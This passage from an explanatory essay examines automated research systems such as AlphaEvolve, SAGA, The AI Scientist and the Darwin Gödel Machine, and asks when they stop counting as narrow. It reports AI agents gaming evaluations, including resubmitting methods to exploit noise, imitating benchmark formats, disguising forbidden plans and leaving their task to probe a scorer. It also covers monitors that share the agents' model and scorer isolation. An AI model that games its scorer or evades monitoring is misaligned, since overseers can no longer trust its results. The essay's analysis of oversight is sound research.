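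Five agents worked on each target in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results. The leading method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten targets, which is good evidence that the gains were not limited to the scores the agents were optimising. When agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over.

The mitigation was partial, however. In two test runs on the tendency to agree with mistaken users, the full system closed 23.3% and 29.4% of the gap. The target models were small, with about 2 to 7 billion parameters, though the chosen methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

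The agents' best methods also beat the best ideas from experienced human researchers on all seven targets for which people had proposed ideas. But the people submitted a single idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' best method was selected from roughly 150. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. A fairer test would give people the same feedback and number of attempts.

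Fixed measures can also miss harm. The researchers tested mathematics, general knowledge and instruction following to catch methods that damaged a model's other abilities. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points for five of the targets. The methods still passed because, with 200 test prompts, the rule reliably caught only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. A larger test or stricter rule might have changed which methods won.

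People controlled the measures, but some benchmarks used a language model to grade answers. In another set of tests, Petri, Claude Sonnet 4.6 both held the conversations and judged them. Nobody used the Petri scores to choose among the main methods, so the agents had not adapted to them, but the scores could still reflect preferences that Claude models share. In a later experiment, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to do well in Petri. The trained model reached 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. Because Petri was the objective in that experiment, the score is weaker evidence of a general improvement.

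A monitor also searched the agents' records for cheating and confirmed it for 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same method in the hope that random variation would raise its score. In the other cases, agents imitated the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the 39 became a reported method. The true rate could be higher because the monitor ran on the same model as the agents. Chen and colleagues also note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

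The contrast with the rejected papers suggests that agents do better when people have already settled what counts as evidence, but the two studies differ in other ways too. Beating an untrained model is easier than writing a paper for a leading conference, and these agents could learn from hundreds of scored attempts. Chen and colleagues chose their targets partly because benchmarks for them already existed, and they warn that the results may not extend to problems that are hard to measure.

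### How often published systems have an external check

In their August 2026 survey *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues looked at what outsiders can verify. They screened 125 candidates, read the papers on 24 working systems in full, and recorded which materials and checks were public for each system.

| Evidence | Share of the 24 systems |
|---|---|
| Released code | 83% |
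| Released random seeds or records of the runs | 38% |
| Reported any check that the result was new | 38% |

Released code lets other people run a system again, but without the seeds or records they may be unable to reproduce the run behind a particular claim. Reproducing a result is also different from testing it externally. If a paper used a weak baseline, rerunning its code would reproduce the unfair comparison.

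Nine of the systems fed their results back into their next step. Seven did so without testing the results independently, and an eighth succeeded according to its developers, but had no outside check. The ninth, CAMEO, took physical measurements in its loop, but it dates from 2020 and did not use a language model. No system built on a language model had shown an externally validated test inside its loop.

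The survey's sample is small, and the people who classified the systems agreed less often about autonomy and novelty checks than about released materials. The survey also concentrates on computational research, where physical tests are rare, so its figures don't show how common external checks are in robotic laboratories such as the one at Chalmers.

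## Where the description "narrow system" stops fitting

Calling a discovery system narrow can mean that people set its task in advance, that its outputs stay within one domain, or that it cannot change how its success is measured. The table shows who makes each decision in five systems and which of these claims stay true throughout a run. In its autopilot mode, SAGA runs without feedback from scientists.

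| System | Problem | Objective | Experiments | Verdict | Claims that stay true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | People | People | People, through the scorer | People | Task, domain, measure |
| SAGA on autopilot | People | Models, starting from objectives that people supply | Models on the computer, people in the laboratory | People | Task, domain |
| Consensus system for 3-SAT | People | Models, starting from one objective that people wrote | People set the tests, and model-written objectives decide which designs take the larger ones | People | Task, domain |
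| The AI Scientist | Model, within a theme or template | Model | Model | Model | Domain |
| ScientistTwo | People | Published benchmarks and a model reviewer | Models | Models | Task, domain |

Some of these entries are simplified. The third claim no longer holds for AlphaEvolve if the user adds a model as a grader and the search acts on its grades. In SAGA and the consensus system, models rewrite the scorers that guide the search, but they cannot alter a laboratory assay or the set of 3-SAT tests. ScientistTwo has to beat a published result that it cannot change, but a model decides when the paper is good enough.

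The three claims fail at different points, so people who disagree about where a system stops being narrow may have different claims in mind.

### A general model in a restricted setting

The description may never have fitted, because the proposer is a general language model. A specialised model that predicts how strongly a molecule inhibits bacteria can do nothing else, but the Gemini models in AlphaEvolve could also write an essay or explain a contract. Only the surrounding software keeps them to editing a program. If the limits come from that software, anyone who changes it has a general system. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) make a related point about agents in general in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, which is that one underlying model can have very different properties as an agent, depending on its environment and tools.

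A system with a fixed scorer and much freer proposers puts this answer to the test. Xin, Siow and colleagues (2026), in *EurekAgent*, gave general coding agents a problem, a budget and a hidden scorer. The work goes through three stages:

1. One agent checks the setup, tests the scoring service and installs software. If the problem is unclear, it can ask a person.
2. Another agent studies the best solutions so far, searches the web and writes several hypotheses.
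3. Separate agents develop these hypotheses in parallel, submit solutions and revise them according to their scores. Stages 2 and 3 then repeat.

The agents choose their own methods and have a command line and a web browser. They can submit solutions and receive scores, but they cannot read or edit the scoring code, which runs outside their workspace. The software also blocks changes to the official result files. On a 26-circle packing problem, the system scored 2.635999 for less than $11 in model calls, compared with the previous best AI result of 2.635986. Hiding the scorer prevents tampering, but an agent could still find a loophole by trial and error.

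Judged by the three claims, a run of EurekAgent is about as narrow as a run of AlphaEvolve. People set the task, submissions have a required format, and the agents cannot edit the scorer. But the second claim covers only what a system submits, and EurekAgent's agents also browse, install software and run commands. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents under evaluation had left their task, apparently to learn how the scorer worked. A proposer that can only return edits to one function has far fewer ways to do that.

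There is a good argument that AlphaEvolve is still a narrow system, even though its language model has broad knowledge. Drexler (2019) points out in *Reframing Superintelligence* that a translation system may need to know about history, chemistry and human motives, yet its task is still to turn one text into another. This argument works well for a model that receives a prompt and returns edits, but less well for an agent with a command line, which can use its knowledge to do things that nobody asked for. The proposer's generality therefore matters more as its access grows.

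### When models write the objectives

People who write a scorer know what the search is optimizing for. Once models write the scorers, people still know the goal, but they may learn what the search rewarded only by reading the code afterwards. The description "narrow system" then no longer fits for someone who relied on a fixed measure of success.

SAGA's models write objectives, but its outputs stay in one domain. In an antibiotic experiment, Du and colleagues supplied objectives for high potency against the bacterium *E. coli* and low toxicity, and told the system to avoid the core structures of existing antibiotics. In autopilot mode, a model analysing the results found that drug-likeness (how closely a molecule's properties resemble those of known drugs) tended to fall as predicted activity rose, and that many top molecules contained chemical groups that the body breaks down quickly.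 Another model then added scorers for metabolic stability and drug-likeness. Experts later confirmed that the stability scorer was correct.

When Du and colleagues ran the search with only the starting objectives, it exploited the activity score and produced molecules with much lower drug-likeness. Letting models write objectives brought the candidates closer to what chemists want. Some of this improvement was to be expected, because drug-likeness was also one of the five measures the scientists used to evaluate the candidates.

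The laboratory tests are independent of all these scores. Du and colleagues made the top 28 molecules and tested them together with a substance that helps drugs enter the bacteria. Four molecules cut bacterial growth by more than 80% at the tested concentration. Only one of the four had minimal toxicity to two types of human cell at the concentration needed to stop the bacteria, and Du and colleagues say its potency still needs to improve. One starting point out of 28 is a useful result at this stage of drug discovery, but we can't tell from it how many a search with fixed objectives would have found.

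SAGA can be called narrow in that it searched only small molecules and could not influence the assay. But the first limit is not a good reason to expect a harmless output, because small molecules include both medicines and poisons, and the objective steers the search towards one or the other.

SAGA's three modes also make the line hard to draw. In co-pilot mode, scientists work with both the model that analyses results and the model that plans objectives. In semi-pilot mode, they give feedback only on the analysis, and on autopilot they give none. A user can change the mode without changing the molecules or the search method. If a system stops being narrow when it writes objectives, then whether SAGA is narrow depends on how it is run.

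### When models choose the problem or judge the result

Another answer is that the description stops fitting when a system chooses its own problem. People deciding whether a system is safe to run will usually ask what it is for. With SAGA, they can learn that the goal is an antibiotic and object before the run begins. The AI Scientist comes up with its research question during the run, so beforehand they can assess only the theme and the tools. Machine learning is also a less limiting domain than SAGA's, because it includes research on the kind of model that runs the pipeline.

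A system that chooses its own problems can still be narrow in other ways. Lenat's AM chose its own problems but could do nothing outside mathematics. Even when such a system is narrow, people lose the assurance that comes from knowing its task.

A third candidate is the point where a model takes over the verdict on the finished work. The argument is that a verdict can reverse all the earlier decisions. If a person can still reject the work, the model's choices of problem, objective and experiment are effectively proposals. Once a model also decides whether to accept the result, people make no decisions between the idea and the claim.

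ScientistTwo comes close to this. Nam and colleagues describe most of its stages as one repeated procedure, in which an agent produces something and a critic accepts it, rejects it or sends it back for revision. The critics' questions include the following:

- Can the weaknesses found in the earlier work guide a new improvement?
- Is the idea new?
- Does the method beat the published result?
- Does the study separate the contribution of each part of the method?
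- Does the paper meet the standard of the conference?

Comparison with a published number largely settles whether ScientistTwo beat the earlier result, but models answer the other questions by judgment. The first claim still holds for ScientistTwo because people chose the problem. However, a person who wanted to know whether the paper was any good would have to assess the evidence afresh.

A human verdict protects people only if the person giving it has enough information. Someone who reads only the finished paper may approve a bad study, as the model reviewer often did in the tests by Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah. A final veto also comes too late to stop anything an agent does during the run, such as interfering with another computer. The verdict is therefore a poor place to draw the line for someone worried about the agent's actions, though it works better for someone worried about false results.

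### Services with bounded tasks

Drexler's account supports the opposite answer, that a system can hand over all these decisions and still consist of bounded tasks. Drexler describes advanced AI as a collection of services, such as translating a text or proposing a design. Each service has a task with limits on its scope and duration, and developing a new service is itself a bounded task. In an example from engineering design, the work divides as follows:

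1. A conversational service turns a client's request into an informal description.
2. A second service turns the description into technical specifications, and helps to refine the objectives and constraints.
3. A design service generates candidates, simulates them and scores them against the objectives and constraints.
4. A library stores useful designs for later work.

SAGA fits much of this description, although Drexler wrote it years before SAGA and the comparison is an inference. One model plans objectives, another turns them into code, an optimiser searches, and a third model analyses the results. None of these components has to pursue an aim beyond its own step.

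Drexler also argues that a goal such as "find a safe new antibiotic" can bound a system's task without a formal definition. Nobody has formally defined translation, he notes, yet developers build translation systems whose task is clear enough, because the training data, objectives and resource limits define it implicitly. He also responds to the worry that every service needs another service to develop it. The regress is "loopy, not infinite", he says, because services that develop services can also develop one another.

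This is a serious argument that a system can write objectives without becoming an agent with open-ended aims, but it doesn't show that the system is narrow. Drexler writes of services "both narrow and broad", and expects them together to cover an ever wider range of human tasks. He claims that people could manage such a collection, not that its range of outputs has a limit.

A system made of bounded parts is also not necessarily bounded as a whole. Suppose a model revises the objective ten times, and each version's ranking of candidates has a correlation of 0.9 with the previous version's. A reviewer who compared each version with the one before would see only small changes. But if the changes are independent and the correlations multiply, the final objective has a correlation of only 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, with the original. The search would then reward something quite different, even though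 every model call followed its prompt. Drexler himself warns that connected services could develop unintended agent-like behaviour, and that there is "no bright line between agents and non-agents".

Drexler's design example also includes a client. The second service refines objectives in conversation with people, and he treats their oversight as a source of value because the point of a design is to give them what they want. On autopilot, SAGA has the same structure but refines its objectives without the conversation that ties them to human wishes.

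Drexler distinguishes between trying to give advice that would work if the client followed it and trying to get the client to follow it, which rewards manipulation. ScientistTwo puts part of its effort into getting papers accepted when it revises them for its model reviewer, although the experiments it adds can also improve the research. Drexler's distinction suggests that an unbounded effort to win acceptance would be the more worrying part, even in a system where every task has a limit.

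### A fixed benchmark and a changing agent

In Drexler's design example, no component has the task of optimising its own structure, a condition that some newer systems break. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding system from 2025, rewrites the code of its own agent and tests the new versions on a benchmark that people chose. Its measure of success is as fixed as AlphaEvolve's, but the agent being measured can change how it works.

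Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, have a notation that makes the difference precise. They describe an agent after t rounds of change as

Aₜ = (Sₜ, Hₜ, θₜ).

Sₜ stands for the agent's assets, meaning its memory, skills, tools and context. Hₜ is its architecture, which includes the software around the model and how several agents work together. θₜ stands for the model's parameters. When the agent works on a task, it produces an artifact z, such as a repaired program. Feedback on z can lead to a better z, or to a proposed new agent, which becomes Aₜ₊₁ if the system accepts it.

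Zhou and colleagues place AlphaEvolve's search for algorithms on the side of z, because it improves task programs rather than the agent. In the same notation, the Darwin Gödel Machine changes Hₜ. The contrast is imperfect because AlphaEvolve can also evolve the instructions in its prompts, which arguably belong to Sₜ. But a better prompt for one problem changes much less than new code for the agent.

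A system described as narrow can gain new abilities while its task and benchmark stay the same. Suppose a coding agent solves 30% of a benchmark, then rewrites itself to search the web for similar bugs, solves 35%, and keeps the change. The agent can now take actions that its first version could not, and that the people who approved the first version never considered. A sandbox without internet access would have prevented this, but the limit would then have come from the sandbox, not the benchmark.

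A fixed benchmark is also weaker evidence about a changing agent than about a single program. Zhou and colleagues advise comparing the updated agent with the unchanged one on tasks not used in the updates. Otherwise, an agent that has adapted to its evaluator can appear to have improved in general.

SAGA therefore differs from AlphaEvolve by changing what counts as a good answer but not the agent that looks for it, while the Darwin Gödel Machine does the reverse. Someone who draws the line at model-written objectives would have to call the Darwin Gödel Machine narrower than SAGA, even though it rewrites itself. That seems wrong if "narrow" is meant to indicate how predictable a system's behaviour is.

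### A scientist without agency

The proposals so far concern which decisions a model should make. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) questions whether the system should be an agent at all. Its concern is generalist agents that plan, act and pursue goals across almost all human tasks. According to the paper, experiments and scenarios have shown that such agents may deceive people or pursue goals that no operator gave them, such as self-preservation.

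They propose a non-agentic system called Scientist AI as a safer basis for further progress. It would help human researchers make scientific progress, including in AI safety, and could act as a guardrail against agents that other people build. Despite the similar name, it has little in common with The AI Scientist, which does the research itself.

On this approach, a system could know a great deal about every science and still be acceptable, provided it did not pursue goals of its own. Bengio and colleagues do not apply this idea to the systems in the table, but it would make the feedback loop between model and search matter more than the scientific domain. A model that answers a chemist's question about a molecule is closer to their proposal than the same model running SAGA's planner, where its answer immediately changes what the search does next.

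One difficulty with this inference is that many of the calls inside The AI Scientist are also simple requests for an answer, such as whether a plot is misleading. The pipeline acts on the answers without human approval. A non-agentic model can therefore become part of an agentic system if someone writes code that connects its answers to actions. The proposal needs to limit how people use the model as well as how they build it.

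### Four scales in place of a line

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer a way to avoid choosing a single point. They grade AI agents from 0 to 5 on four dimensions:

- **Autonomy** is how far the agent can act without outside direction.
- **Efficacy** is how much it can affect its environment. The grade is higher if the environment is physical than if it is simulated, or if the agent affects the world only through people.
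- **Goal complexity** runs from a single direct goal to the ability to generate goals without limit and interpret underspecified objectives.
- **Generality** runs from one task to all human cognitive tasks.

Their grades for four familiar systems show how far the dimensions can come apart.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
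| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The self-driving car is less general than ChatGPT-3.5 but is graded higher on everything else. It is narrow because it only drives, but it can hurt someone without any person acting on its output. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that specialised agents may pose serious problems within their domain, though they are less likely than general ones to affect many sectors at once.

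They do not grade discovery systems, so any placement is an inference. A run of AlphaEvolve looks much like AlphaGo on goal complexity, since it pursues one goal through a long series of steps. SAGA on autopilot would rank higher because it has to balance and revise several objectives. The two hardly differ in the range of tasks in a single run. The AI Scientist fits part of the description of level 5, because it interprets an underspecified theme, but it doesn't generate goals without limit.

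On these scales, SAGA is less narrow than AlphaEvolve in goal complexity and probably in autonomy, but it is doubtful that SAGA is more general. The scales are more informative than a yes or no, and they also capture changes that the four decisions miss. For example, if someone connected AlphaEvolve to a robotic laboratory, people could still choose the problem, write the objective and give the verdict, but the system's efficacy would rise because its candidates would lead directly to physical tests.

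However, none of the profile's four dimensions directly records whether a system can change the measure by which people judge it. Two systems could have the same grades even though only one can edit its scorer, and that difference is critical for automated discovery. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest periodic review for agents with little autonomy and, for agents with a lot of it, continuous monitoring with a way to override them, but someone still has to decide at which grade the stricter rule begins.

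### How much does a human goal determine?

In all five systems in the table, a person states the top-level goal, however many decisions the models make. People who want to keep the word "narrow" can also point to this, but the goals differ greatly in how much they specify.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention information theory as one way to measure the complexity of a goal, and a similar calculation can estimate how much a goal leaves open. Suppose a field contains N equally likely research questions and n of them fit the goal. Choosing one question takes log₂(N) bits. The person who states the goal supplies log₂(N/n) of them, and the system supplies the other log₂(n) by choosing among the questions that fit. If N is 1,048,576 and n is 16,384, the person supplies 6 bits and the system 14. The system therefore supplies 70% of the bits, even though the goal rules out more than 98% of the questions.

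In practice, a system is not equally likely to choose each available question. One with strong habits, like Fujimura's agents, which repeatedly use satellite data, has less freedom than the number of questions suggests. But the person who states the goal may not know those habits, and an expert's ability to predict a choice doesn't mean that person made it.

The goal must also define what counts as success. The 50-point problem does this almost completely, because a drawing that contains a triangle breaks the rules regardless of anyone's opinion. "Find a new antibiotic" defines success less completely, but lab tests can still clearly show that a molecule fails, as they did for most of SAGA's 28 molecules.

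The consensus experiment falls between these cases. Its goal was an efficient solver for large 3-SAT problems, and Zhang and colleagues tried several fixed objectives that were all plausible versions of it. Every search began with a solver that could reach 453 variables. After 56 new designs, the two runs with the expert objective had reached 1,280 and 640 variables, and a run with a model-written objective had reached 905. Three runs with two other objectives, one based on the solve rate at 320 variables and one on an average of logarithms, were still at 453. The researchers had picked some objectives to expose faults, and the gap between the two expert runs shows that chance played a part. Even so, a person could state this goal clearly and get no progress from a search that pursued a plausible version of it.

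Zhang and colleagues add that in real research the goal is often unclear at the start, and that people may want accuracy, low cost and novelty at once, without a stable order of priority. Such a goal cannot guide a system by itself, because someone or something has to keep interpreting it. If a model does this, people still set the overall goal, but the model's interpretation of it determines which results are preferred.

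The theme that people gave The AI Scientist for its workshop trial, roughly "study deep learning's limitations", is weaker still. A paper fits the theme if it finds a limitation or tries to overcome one, whether or not it succeeds. The theme excludes papers on other subjects, but hardly any experimental result could show that the system had failed to do what people asked, so the first claim of narrowness holds only in the sense that somebody named a subject.

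Supervisors often give people broad goals like this. Xin and colleagues compare their agents to a capable doctoral student, who needs autonomy, feedback and supervision more than minute-by-minute instructions. The comparison is a good argument for giving agents broad research goals. But nobody would call a student a narrow system because a supervisor had chosen the topic, so the comparison does little to support calling the agents "narrow".

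The problems given to ScientistTwo leave less for the system to decide, because a method fails if it doesn't beat the published result. People could make the workshop theme more demanding in the same way, by naming a dataset and stating in advance which result would count against the hypothesis. They would then have chosen much of the research question themselves.
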